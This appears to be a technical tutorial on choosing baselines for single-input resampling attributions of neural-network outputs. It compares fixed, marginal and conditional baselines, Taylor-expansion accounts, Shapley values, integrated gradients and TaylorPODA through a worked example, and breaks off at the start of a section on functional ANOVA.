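# Choosing a baseline when attributing a network's output to a single input by resampling

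## What resampling one input measures

A neural network computes an output from many inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application. An attribution is a number for how much one of those inputs contributed to the output in a particular case. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements among them to mathematical choices that users rarely see. One of these choices is what to compare the input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that blaming an outcome on a cause means imagining the same situation without the cause. An attribution therefore needs something to represent the input's absence.

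The stand-in is necessary because most networks cannot run with an input missing. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) considered three ways to handle this, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) reviewed in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* when they extended the method to image networks. The first is to mark the value as unknown, which few models allow. The second is to retrain the model without the input, which is infeasible for a large network and thousands of pixels. The third, resampling, is to simulate the absence by averaging the model's output over other values the input might have had.

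Write f for the model and x for the explained input, meaning the particular input whose output someone wants to attribute. Let x_i be the coordinate under study and x_-i all the others. The baseline distribution Q is the distribution that supplies replacement values z for x_i. The single-input resampling score is then

A_i = f(x) − E_Q[f(z, x_-i)],

where E_Q stands for the average over draws of z from Q. To compute it, run the model on x, put a draw z in place of x_i while leaving everything else alone, run the model again, repeat with fresh draws, and subtract the average of the new outputs from the original one. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, write down this same expression for a function of two variables.

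A positive score means that the actual value of x_i gives a higher output than replacement values give on average, and a negative score means that it gives a lower one. If f is constant, the score is 0. If f returns its one input, the score is x minus the mean of Q. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris interpret this difference in a companion post as how extreme the value is for its distribution. For a linear model with weight w_i, the score is w_i times the difference between x_i and the mean of Q. Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula for linear models with independent inputs in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

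The scale of f matters too. Suppose that resampling lowers a class probability from 0.9 to 0.5 in one case and from 0.99 to 0.9 in another. On the probability scale the scores are 0.4 and 0.09. In base-2 log-odds, the scale that Zintgraf and colleagues use for class probabilities, the drops are about 3.2 and 3.5, and the order of the two cases flips. (They average the probabilities first and take log-odds afterwards. For units inside the network they use the plain difference, which is A_i exactly.)

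### Three kinds of baseline

Q may depend on the other inputs x_-i, but it should not depend on x_i, or some of the information meant to be removed will remain. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes this a formal requirement and identifies two practices that break it: blurring part of an image, which leaves large shapes visible, and a common procedure for tabular data that draws only values different from the actual one. The 26 explanation methods it catalogues use 14 ways of removing inputs. Most of the debate about baselines concerns three of these.

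The simplest baseline is a fixed value. Q then puts all its weight on one point, and the average in the formula reduces to a single run of the model. Common choices are zero, the input's mean, or a gray patch in an image. For language models, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) gives as examples a padding token (a filler symbol) and an embedding (the vector a network uses to represent a word) made up of zeros. Replacing an input with an uninformative value to see how the model does without it is also called ablation.

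Marginal resampling draws x_i from its overall distribution in the data, ignoring the values of the other inputs. For an image, Zintgraf and colleagues do this by replacing a patch with the one at the same location in another image. Methods that remove many inputs at once may draw them jointly or separately, but with a single input the two are the same.

Conditional resampling draws x_i from its distribution given the values of the other inputs, so that the replacement fits its surroundings. Estimating that distribution is hard, so Zintgraf and colleagues condition a patch only on the pixels around it and assume a multivariate normal distribution. A pixel then gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbors.

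Marginal and conditional draws are equivalent when the inputs are independent. When the inputs are dependent, marginal draws can produce off-distribution inputs, which are combinations of values that the data would rarely or never contain. Those who favor marginal draws and those who favor conditional ones disagree mainly about whether this is a defect or the purpose of resampling.

### A worked example

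Suppose we want to explain the output of f(x, y) = x² + xy at x = 3, y = 2, where x and y now denote the two coordinates and f = 9 + 6 = 15. In the data, X and Y are jointly Gaussian with means of 1, variances of 4 and 3 respectively, and a covariance of 3. Their correlation is about 0.87, so either one predicts the other fairly well.

Replacing x by z while y stays at 2 gives the output z² + 2z. If Q has mean m and variance s², the average of z² is m² + s², so the average output is m² + s² + 2m. We therefore need only m and s² for each baseline. The fixed values have s² = 0, and the marginal distribution has m = 1 and s² = 4. For the conditional distribution, the standard Gaussian formulas give a mean of 1 + (3/3)(2 − 1) = 2 and a variance of 4 − 3²/3 = 1.

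| Baseline for x | m | s² | Average output after replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Fixed at 1, the mean | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Marginal draws | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Conditional draws, given y = 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The model, the case and the input are the same in every row, but the score ranges from 6 to 15 because each row uses a different baseline. All four scores are correct. The first compares x = 3 with x = 0, the second with a typical x, the third with an x picked at random from the data, and the fourth with an x picked at random from cases that share y = 2. The second and third scores differ only because f is nonlinear in x.

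The marginal row also includes values that are very unlikely when y = 2. About 2 percent of draws are −3 or lower, which is at least five standard deviations below the conditional mean.

An input can score zero even where the output changes steeply with it, because its actual value happens to produce the average output. With marginal draws and y = 2, for example, the score is zero at x ≈ 1.83, where x² + 2x equals the average output of 7.

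### Estimating the score by sampling

Nobody has a formula for the average output of a real network, so we estimate it from N draws. The first term, f(x), is exact, so all the sampling error comes from the second term. The standard error of that term is the standard deviation of the resampled outputs divided by the square root of N.

In the example with marginal draws, z² + 2z equals (z + 1)² − 1, where z + 1 is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 4. The variance of its square is 2·4² + 4·2²·4 = 96, so the standard deviation is about 9.8. A hundred draws therefore give a standard error near 1 on a score of 8, and a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 10. With ten draws the standard error is 3.1, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 9,600 draws. Conditional draws spread less here (standard deviation 6.2), and a fixed baseline has no sampling error.

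Zintgraf and colleagues used 10 draws per estimate and saw no significant difference with more, probably in part because they average each pixel's score over many overlapping patches. Even with 10 draws, one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explained a model of hourly bicycle rentals by averaging attributions over 100 reference cases drawn from the data. The attribution to the hour of the day was −10, with a 95 percent interval from −36 to 15. On the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1, so the estimate from 100 references very likely had the wrong sign. Their attributions were Shapley values (defined below) rather than single-input scores, but sampling error is calculated the same way for both.

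More draws estimate the mean more precisely, but the mean can still be a poor summary. In the worked example, the average score is +8, but about 16 percent of marginal draws produce an output above 15, and compared with those draws, x = 3 lowered the output. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day had a tiny mean attribution, yet it had the largest absolute attribution of any input in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread before relying on the average, which seems sensible and requires no extra computation because the individual outputs are already available.

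Conditional draws add a further error that more sampling cannot remove, because the analyst must first estimate the conditional distribution. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes this step as more complex and error-prone than the alternatives. In the example, if the analyst fitted a conditional mean of 2.5 instead of 2, with the variance right, the score would be 2.75 instead of 6.

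### One case or a whole dataset

A_i concerns one explained input, and its signed average over a dataset is a poor measure of how important an input is in general. In the example, the average of A_x over all cases is 3 with marginal draws, which is just the covariance of X and Y. With conditional draws, the average is exactly 0 for any model. Averaging f over X given Y, and then over Y, gives the overall average of f, so the positive and negative scores cancel.

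Measures of importance for a whole dataset therefore usually work with the loss, a penalty for how wrong a prediction is. The permutation test, an old and popular measure, shuffles one input's values among the cases and records how much the loss rises. This is also marginal resampling, but it compares average losses, whereas A_i compares outputs. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) defines the predictive power of a group of inputs as how much they reduce the expected loss compared with always predicting the mean. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) sets out marginal and conditional versions of that measure, so measuring importance for a whole dataset still requires choosing a baseline.

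A_i measures how much an input moved the output, whether or not the output was right. It therefore needs no labels, unlike measures that score predictions against the correct answers. An input can have a large score on a case because it moved the model toward a wrong answer.

### One input or several

The effects of changing inputs one at a time also need not add up to the effect of changing them together. With the baseline fixed at 0, x in the example scores 15 and y scores 15 − f(3, 0) = 6. These scores sum to 21, but setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output by only 15. Both scores include the product xy, which equals 6 and becomes 0 when either input is set to 0.

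Resampling one input can also understate its importance. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes French. If one word of a long French sentence is replaced with an English one, the classifier still gives French a high probability, so each word scores close to zero, although replacing all of them would change the answer. They also mention exclusive-or, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The second input is 0 in both (1, 0) and (0, 0), but its score is positive in the first case and negative in the second. A quick check for interactions is to replace a group of inputs jointly and compare the change with the sum of their individual scores. If the two differ, the inputs interact, but a match doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel.

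Completeness means that the attributions of all inputs sum to the output minus the baseline output, f(x) − f(x′) for a fixed baseline input x′. The single-input score does not always satisfy it, as the total of 21 against 15 shows, but two well-known methods do.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is an input's average effect over all orders of switching the inputs from baseline to actual value. The single-input score is the effect in only the orders where input i is switched last, which are 1/d of all orders for d inputs. In the example with baseline (0, 0), switching x first adds 9 and switching it second adds 15, so the Shapley value of x is 12, and the Shapley value of y is 3.

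Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivative of f with respect to input i along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the explained input x. The attribution of input i is this average times (x_i − x′_i). In the example, this method also gives 12 and 3.

That agreement is specific to that function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each number. The single-input score assigns 1 to each, because setting either number to 0 reduces the output to 0. The single-input score takes far less computation than an exact Shapley value, since it requires the model's output only with each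 input removed in turn, while the Shapley value in general requires the output for every subset of the d inputs, 2^d in all.

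## How the score relates to a Taylor expansion

The single-input score, the Shapley value and integrated gradients can give three different answers for the same model, input and baseline. A Taylor expansion explains most of these differences. It writes a function as a sum of powers of the distance from one point, with the function's derivatives at that point as coefficients. For a function g of one variable, expanded at the point a,

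g(t) = g(a) + g′(a)(t − a) + ½ g″(a)(t − a)² + …,

where the k-th term contains the k-th derivative divided by k! (1·2·…·k). For a polynomial the sum ends after finitely many terms and the expansion is exact.

We can expand the single-input score around either the explained input x or a separate reference point b. When both expansions are valid, they give the same score but split it into different terms, which is why two papers by the same lead author seem to contradict each other.

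### Expanding at the explained input

Resampling changes x_i and nothing else, so f(z, x_-i) is a function of the single variable z. Expanding it at z = x_i gives

f(z, x_-i) = f(x) + Σ_k (1/k!) ∂_i^k f(x) (z − x_i)^k,

where ∂_i^k f(x) is the k-th derivative of f in input i, taken at x, and k runs from 1 upward. Now average over Q and subtract the result from f(x). The two copies of f(x) cancel, which leaves

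A_i = −Σ_k (1/k!) ∂_i^k f(x) E_Q[(z − x_i)^k].

Derivatives in the other inputs do not appear, because those inputs never move. If Q has mean m and variance s², the first term is

∂_i f(x) (x_i − m),

which is the gradient times the distance of the input from the baseline mean. The average of (z − x_i)² is s² + (x_i − m)², so the second term is

−½ ∂_i² f(x) [s² + (x_i − m)²].

In the running example, f(x, y) = x² + xy at x = 3, y = 2. The slope in x is 2x + y = 8, the second derivative is 2, and all higher derivatives are zero. Marginal draws have m = 1 and s² = 4, so the first term is 8·2 = 16 and the second is −(4 + 4) = −8. Their sum is 8, which matches the score computed directly. The other baselines work the same way:

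| Baseline for x | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 24 | −9 | 15 |
| Fixed at 1, the mean | 16 | −4 | 12 |
| Marginal draws | 16 | −8 | 8 |
| Conditional draws, given y = 2 | 8 | −2 | 6 |

The first term is too high in every row, because the function curves upward and is steeper at x = 3 than at the lower values that replace it. With marginal draws it is twice the score. It is also the same for marginal draws as for a baseline fixed at their mean, so anyone who uses the gradient alone cannot tell these two baselines apart. (Researchers who swap activations inside a network often use this first term as a cheap approximation.)

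With m = 0, the first term becomes gradient times input, an older attribution method. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) derive it this way in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*. Gradient times input therefore has a baseline of zero, although its formula doesn't mention one. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by instead treating the method as integrated gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero.

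### Mean, variance and higher moments

The expansion shows that if f is a polynomial of degree K in x_i, the score depends on Q only through its first K moments (the averages of z, z², and so on up to z^K). The running example has degree 2 in x, so any distribution with mean 1 and variance 4 gives x a score of 8.

With a cubic, skewness matters too. For f(x) = x³ at x = 2 and a baseline with mean 0 and variance 1, the score is 8 minus the average of z³, where z is drawn from the baseline. The score is 8 for a standard normal baseline, 6 for an exponential distribution shifted to have mean 0, and 10 for its mirror image. A user who reports only the mean and variance has therefore not fully described the baseline unless the distribution is normal or the model is at most quadratic in the input.

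Using the mean m of Q as the baseline, instead of the full distribution, can change the score. If we expand f(z, x_-i) around z = m and average over Q, the linear term vanishes. To leading order, the two scores therefore differ by half the second derivative at m times the variance. In the example this is ½·2·4 = 4, the gap between 12 and 8. If f is convex in x_i, the score with the baseline fixed at the mean is never lower than the score with the full distribution.

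The attribution also depends on the distance between the input and the baseline, which Deng and colleagues described as a problem in 2020. With a black image as the baseline, the distance is about 255 for a white pixel and close to 0 for a black one, so the white pixel tends to get the larger attribution even when the object in the picture is black. They recommended keeping the distance similar across pixels, for example by averaging over several baselines drawn with a small variance. A common version draws these baselines by adding normal noise with mean zero to the input x.

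Centering Q on x_i removes the advantage of white pixels, but it has a serious drawback for the single-input score. It makes m = x_i, so the first term is zero and the score is mostly −½ ∂_i² f(x) s². The score then measures the model's curvature at x instead of its slope. In a linear model, every input would score exactly zero, however large its weight. Expected gradients, the method for which Deng and colleagues discuss this baseline, has the same problem. It averages integrated gradients over sampled baselines, and for a linear model that average is w_i times the mean difference between x_i and its baseline value, which is zero.

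### Expanding at a reference point

Now expand f at a point b that need not equal x. All inputs can differ from their reference values, so the expansion contains products such as (x_1 − b_1)²(x_2 − b_2). Let κ be a list of exponents, one for each input, and let c_κ be the matching mixed derivative of f at b, divided by κ_1!·κ_2!·…·κ_d!. Then

f(x) = f(b) + Σ_κ c_κ (x_1 − b_1)^κ_1 · … · (x_d − b_d)^κ_d.

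Replacing x_i by z leaves every term without input i as it was, so those terms cancel when we take the difference. In the terms with input i, only one factor changes. The score is therefore

A_i = Σ c_κ · [product of (x_j − b_j)^κ_j over j ≠ i] · {(x_i − b_i)^κ_i − E_Q[(z − b_i)^κ_i]},

where the sum includes only terms with κ_i of at least 1. In words, the score is the sum of every term that contains input i, each less its average under the baseline.

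For the running example take b = (1, 1), the means of the two inputs, and write u = x − 1 and v = y − 1. Then

f = 2 + 3u + u² + v + uv,

and at the explained input u = 2 and v = 1, so the terms are 2 + 6 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 15. With marginal draws for x, the average of u is 0 and the average of u² is 4. The score is 6 + (4 − 4) + 2 = 8, as before.

If the baseline is instead fixed at (1, 1), all the averages are zero, and the score of x is the sum of its terms, 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. The score of y is 1 + 2 = 3. The scores sum to 15, but the output changes by only f(x) − f(b) = 15 − 2 = 13. The excess of 2 is the interaction uv, which is counted in both scores. Drawing the two inputs separately from their marginal distributions does not remove it. The scores are then 8 and 3, and the average output with both inputs redrawn is 6, so the scores sum to 11, which is again 2 more than the difference in output,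 15 − 6 = 9.

An interaction among three inputs is counted in three scores, and so on. Interactions can also be negative, and then the scores add up to too little. Suppose f returns 1 when at least one of two switches is on, so that f = a + b − ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1. With both switches on and a baseline of off, each switch has an effect of 1 on its own and a shared effect of −1, so each scores 0 although together they account for the whole output of 1. The same thing happens with the French classifier, in which no single word seems to matter.

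### Two accounts of occlusion

Occlusion is the single-input score with a fixed baseline. Deng and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it contains only an input's own terms and leaves out interactions, so they counted it among the methods with low fidelity to the model. Deng, Zou and colleagues later proved in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) that occlusion contains an input's own terms plus the whole of every interaction that involves it. Occlusion now passed their test for low approximation error, but it failed a different test because it assigns interactions repeatedly.

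Both papers use the same formula for occlusion but expand at different points. The 2020 paper expands at x, where the other inputs have not moved, so every product that includes another input's distance is zero. The 2023 paper expands at a baseline point, where those distances are generally not zero. It mentions the change in a description of its experiments and calls the newer choice "more standard". An intermediate version, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), already covers fourteen methods but still expands at x.

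In the expansion at x, the interaction becomes part of the slope. In terms of u and v, the slope of f in x is 3 + 2u + v, which is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 at the explained input. The 1 comes from y, and multiplying it by the distance u = 2 gives the 2 that appears as the interaction uv in the other expansion.

We can go further and choose any reference value for y. With marginal draws for x, the score of 8 splits as follows:

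| Reference value for y | Part from x alone | Part shared with y | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, the mean of y | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, the actual value of y | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Equal to each draw z | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The third row uses the 2020 choice. The last row follows the 2023 theorem for prediction difference analysis, the resampling method of Zintgraf and colleagues. For that theorem, Deng and colleagues compute a new expansion for each draw and assume that all coordinates of the expansion point equal the drawn value. This assumption does no harm to the total, but it changes the split a great deal, and there is little reason to measure y from a value drawn for x.

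Both accounts are mathematically sound, but the 2020 criticism is misleading because a reader would take it to mean that the score of x does not depend on how x combines with other inputs. But if y were 5 instead of 2, the score of x with the baseline fixed at 1 would be 24 − 6 = 18 instead of 12. The 2023 account is therefore the better guide to what occlusion measures, although its split into own and shared parts cannot be interpreted without knowing the reference point.

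The signs in the 2020 formula are worth checking before computing with it, because the paper's proofs treat them differently. The paper defines distance as baseline minus input, which puts a minus sign in front of the whole sum, as in the derivation above. The proof for integrated gradients keeps this sign, but the proof for occlusion drops it and reverses the distance. With x fixed at 0, the correct terms are 24 − 9 = 15, while the occlusion proof's version would give 24 + 9 = 33.

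### How other methods divide interactions

Attribution methods differ little where an input acts alone, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows in a short proof. Suppose that the output depends on only one coordinate, that inputs with no influence get zero, and that the attributions are complete. That coordinate must then receive the full difference between the output at its actual value and at its baseline value. The methods can differ only in how they treat interactions between inputs.

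In 2023, Deng and colleagues wrote each of their fourteen methods as a weighted sum of own effects and interactions, with a fixed baseline. Three of the results concern the methods compared here:

| Method | Share of an interaction for each input in it | Shares of x₁²x₂x₃² for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Single-input score | All of it | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | Equal shares | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients | In proportion to the exponents | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 |

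The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its inputs because it averages over all orders in which the inputs can switch from baseline to actual value. An interaction is zero until the last of its inputs switches, and each input is last equally often. In the single-input score, input i always switches last, so its score includes the whole interaction.

Integrated gradients assigns input i a share κ_i/n of each term of total degree n. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from b to x, the term is α^n times its value at x. Its derivative in x_i, multiplied by x_i − b_i, is κ_i α^(n−1) times its value at x. Averaging α^(n−1) over α from 0 to 1 gives the factor 1/n.

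In the running example, the interaction is a product in which both exponents are 1, so splitting it equally and splitting it in proportion to the exponents give the same result. With the baseline at (1, 1), both methods attribute 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 to x and 1 + 1 = 2 to y, for a total of 13. The methods would differ for an interaction such as x²y, where an equal split would give x half and a proportional split would give it two thirds.

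Deng and colleagues illustrate the rules with a scene classifier whose output is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). With all three present the output is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, 9 in total. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each. (An overview figure in the paper appears to have the labels of these two methods swapped. The theorems, the proofs and this example all agree with the table above.)

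They also suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better than integrated gradients, which they expect to favor pixels with large values. Their theorem does not quite establish this, because an input's share of each term depends on the exponents, not brightness. But if a model contains both x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂², a large x₁ makes the first term dominate, so x₁ gets close to two thirds of the total interaction. The bias is therefore plausible for some models, though a model with only simple products would not have it.

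Double counting is a fault under the principles that Deng and colleagues propose, which require the shares of each interaction to add up to exactly that interaction. They add that a method which satisfies these principles need not be ideal. Double counting gives the wrong result when the goal is to divide an output among its inputs. The single-input score instead measures what changes when only that input changes. Removing the desk removes the whole interaction, so 2 is the right score for the desk, but it would be a mistake to add the scores of different inputs together.

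### TaylorPODA

*TaylorPODA* (Tang, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) starts from the single-input score and removes the excess. It requires that an input's own effect go entirely to that input, that an interaction go only to the inputs in it, and that the attributions satisfy completeness. Occlusion fails only the completeness requirement. The Shapley value meets all three, but Tang and colleagues consider its equal division of interactions arbitrary when nobody knows how the model works inside.

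Their method needs the size of each interaction, and they measure it with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. It is the part of the output that a group of inputs produces together beyond what its smaller groups produce. For two inputs with a fixed baseline b it equals

f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂).

In the running example this is 15 − 12 − 3 + 2 = 2, the same as uv. Deng and colleagues proved in 2023 that the dividend of any group equals the sum of all Taylor terms that contain exactly the inputs in that group.

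TaylorPODA subtracts from the score A_i a share of every dividend that involves input i. The share that remains is a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights within a group sum to 1. If x has weight w for the interaction in the example, its attribution is 10 + 2w and that of y is 3 − 2w. The sum is 13 for any w, and w = ½ gives the Shapley value.

To choose the weights, Tang and colleagues draw 16 random sets. For each set, they rank the inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, reveal them to the model in that order, and add up how far the expected output is from the actual output at each step. They keep the set with the smallest total.

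They tested the method on six tabular datasets with 100 cases each. TaylorPODA had a lower average error than the Shapley value on all six and a lower one than WeightedSHAP, a variant of the Shapley value with adjustable weights, on two. The improvement over the Shapley value is not very informative, since TaylorPODA's weights are chosen to minimize this error and the Shapley value has no adjustable weights. The result for the plain single-input score, which they included for comparison, is more interesting. It had a lower average error than the Shapley value on four of the six datasets, although the confidence intervals overlap on three of the four. The error depends only on the ranking of the inputs, and double counting often leaves the ranking unchanged.

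The theory has a gap because Tang and colleagues define the output without an input as an average over draws, but equate their attributions with Taylor terms at one fixed point. The attributions and the Taylor terms differ whenever the baseline varies and the model is curved. In the running example with marginal draws, the score of x is 8, while its Taylor terms at the mean sum to 12. Subtracting each term's baseline average, as in the general formula above, makes them equal again. The attributions then sum to f(x) minus the average output instead of f(x) − f(b).

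The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the dividend of every group that contains the input, and the number of groups doubles with each additional input. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, Tang and colleagues considered only groups of at most two pixels. Finding the same interactions with a Taylor expansion would not take less computation because, as *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* stresses, terms beyond the first order need a great many mixed derivatives. The 784 pixels of such an image give 307,720 distinct second-order terms and about 81 million third-order terms.

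### When the expansion is valid

The derivations above assume that f has derivatives of every order at the expansion point and that its Taylor series converges to f over the whole range of Q, including rare extreme draws. They also assume that the moments of Q exist and grow slowly enough that we can average the series term by term. If f is a polynomial, we only need the moments of Q to exist up to the polynomial's degree.

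Other models can fail these conditions even when the score is well defined. Suppose f is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its output always lies between 0 and 1, so the score exists for any baseline. But if Q is a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails, its third moment is not finite, so the third term of the series is undefined.

The sigmoid has derivatives of every order everywhere, but its Taylor series around x = 0 converges only for z within π ≈ 3.14 of zero. A normal baseline gives some probability to values beyond any distance from zero, so its high moments grow fast enough to make the averaged series diverge. The first few terms may still be a good approximation, but adding more eventually makes it worse.

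One remedy is to stop early and keep track of what is left over. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* splits a function into its value at a point, a linear part and an explicit remainder, and attributes each of them separately. For the single-input score this gives

A_i = ∂_i f(x)(x_i − m) − E_Q[R(z)],

where R(z) is the error of the linear approximation at the replacement value z. This equation needs only a first derivative at x and a finite mean. If the second derivative in x_i never exceeds M in size between x and the draws, the average remainder is at most ½M[s² + (x_i − m)²]. In the running example with marginal draws the bound is 8, and the actual error of the first term, 16 − 8, is as large as the bound allows.

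In 2020, Deng and colleagues compared occlusion scores with their second-order Taylor approximations on models trained to recognize handwritten digits. The discrepancy was 0 for a quadratic model, 0.05 percent for a small fully connected network with sigmoid units, and 13 percent for a convolutional network with sigmoid units. The measure as printed squares the errors, so 13 percent corresponds to a typical relative error of about 36 percent. For integrated gradients on the convolutional network, the discrepancy was 40 percent, or about 63 percent before squaring. One likely reason for the difference is that occlusion changes a single pixel, whereas integrated gradients changes all of them at once and so moves much farther from x.

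The 2023 paper reports unsquared errors of 2.5 percent for occlusion and 2.7 percent for prediction difference on a fully connected sigmoid network. The baselines were random perturbations of the input, and the paper gives no result for a convolutional network. The tests confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how well a short expansion works when the replacement comes from a different image.

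### Networks with ReLU units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x). This function has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. On each side of zero it is a straight line, so its second and higher derivatives are zero there.

For f(x) = max(0, x) at x = 2 with a standard normal baseline z, the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so the score is about 1.60. At x = 2 the slope is 1 and all higher derivatives are 0, so the Taylor series for the score has one term, 1·(2 − 0) = 2. The series for f converges everywhere to the line z, which differs from f(z) whenever z is negative. The error of 0.40 is the average amount by which max(0, z) exceeds that line. Moving the expansion point does not remove the error. At b = −1 all derivatives are 0, so the series gives a score of 0, and at b = 0, the mean of the baseline, there is no series because f is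 not differentiable there.

The expansion handles interactions worse. The function min(x₁, x₂) is a small ReLU network, since it equals x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), resampling gives both inputs a score of 1. But near (1, 3) the output is x₁, so the expansion gives x₂ a score of 0. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its mixed derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even when its inputs interact strongly.

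Deng and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote that appears in all three of their papers. They concede that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks, but argue that networks with softplus units, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, can still give insight into them. Tang and colleagues quote this reply and adopt it. Softplus has a sharpness parameter β and computes ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, which approaches max(0, x) as β grows. We can try the reply on the example above:

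| Unit | Score at x = 2 | First two Taylor terms | Draws for which the series at x = 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 4% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 49% |
| ReLU | 1.60 | 2.00 | 50% |

With β = 10 the unit and its score are both close to the ReLU's, but the series is no better than before. It converges only for z within √(x² + (π/β)²) of x, which is barely more than the distance from x to the kink. With β = 1 the first few terms of the series do better, but they describe a unit whose score is 18 percent lower than the ReLU's. No value of β gives both an accurate stand-in and a useful series, so the substitution does not justify reading the scores of a ReLU network as gradient plus curvature. Deng and colleagues seem to have been aware of this, since in 2023 they trained only sigmoid networks for their tests, on the grounds that ReLUs could cause large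 measurement errors.

Much of what they want to show also does not need the reply. The Harsanyi dividend uses only the model's outputs, so it exists for any function. With a fixed baseline, the single-input score of input i is the sum of the dividends of all groups that contain i, and the Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members, whether or not f has derivatives. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the dividend of the pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which reproduces the scores of 1 and the Shapley values of ½. Decompositions that average over a distribution do not need derivatives either. Only the rule for integrated gradients depends on exponents and therefore requires a power series. Tang and colleagues also note that their output-based formula applies to models without derivatives, and they report similar results on such models.

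If no draw takes a ReLU network across a kink, the output is linear in x_i and the score exactly equals the first-order term, ∂_i f(x)(x_i − m). Comparing this term with the sampled score takes one extra gradient computation. If they differ by more than the sampling error, some draws crossed a kink.

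## Decompositions built on a distribution instead of a point

A Taylor expansion separates what each input does alone from what inputs do together, but it needs derivatives, and in a ReLU network it can miss an interaction. We can make the same separation using only the model's outputs, by writing f as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each input (a part that depends on that input alone) and an interaction for each group of two or more inputs. This gives 2^d terms for d inputs.

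Every such decomposition needs a baseline. If the baseline is a single point, the terms are sums of Taylor terms. If it is a distribution, the terms compare the explained input with typical inputs, and it matters whether the inputs are independent.

### The anchored decomposition

With a fixed baseline b, called the anchor, the decomposition's constant term is f(b) and its other terms are the Harsanyi dividends that TaylorPODA uses. The dividend for a single input is the change in output when that input alone moves from its anchor value to its actual value.

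For the running example f(x, y) = x² + xy with the anchor at (1, 1), the terms are

f_0 = f(1, 1) = 2
f_x = f(x, 1) − f(1, 1) = x² + x − 2
f_y = f(1, y) − f(1, 1) = y − 1
f_xy = f(x, y) − f(x, 1) − f(1, y) + f(1, 1) = (x − 1)(y − 1).

At x = 3, y = 2 they are 2 + 10 + 1 + 2 = 15. As with any dividend, each is a sum of Taylor terms, so the main effect of 10 combines the earlier 6 and 4. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation*, derive the same relation. (Their printed formula gives the simplest mixed term a coefficient of ½, which would make the interaction 1 instead of 2. The correct coefficient is 1, because the Taylor series contains the mixed derivative twice, once in each order.)

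They also state that the anchored decomposition is more accurate than a Taylor series when both are cut off at the same order. That is usually true, since a main effect keeps every power of its input, but the Taylor series' errors can cancel. For x² − xy at (1, 1) with the anchor at (0, 0), the first-order Taylor series gives the correct value of 0, while the constant and main effects of the anchored decomposition sum to 1.

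The anchored decomposition does not require the inputs to be independent or even random, as Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) point out in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*. It only requires the model to give an output when some inputs have their actual values and the rest have their anchor values.

Engineers mostly use this decomposition to replace a slow simulation with a few low-order terms that are fast to compute. Zhang, Choi and Karniadakis find in *Anchor Points Matter in ANOVA Decomposition* that the error of this approximation depends strongly on the anchor. Xiong and colleagues group the possible inputs into clusters and use the center of the nearest cluster as the anchor, which was more accurate than averaging over several anchors. This advice doesn't carry over to attribution. An anchor close to x makes the approximation more accurate by leaving little difference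 to approximate, but an attribution is supposed to explain that difference.

### Functional ANOVA

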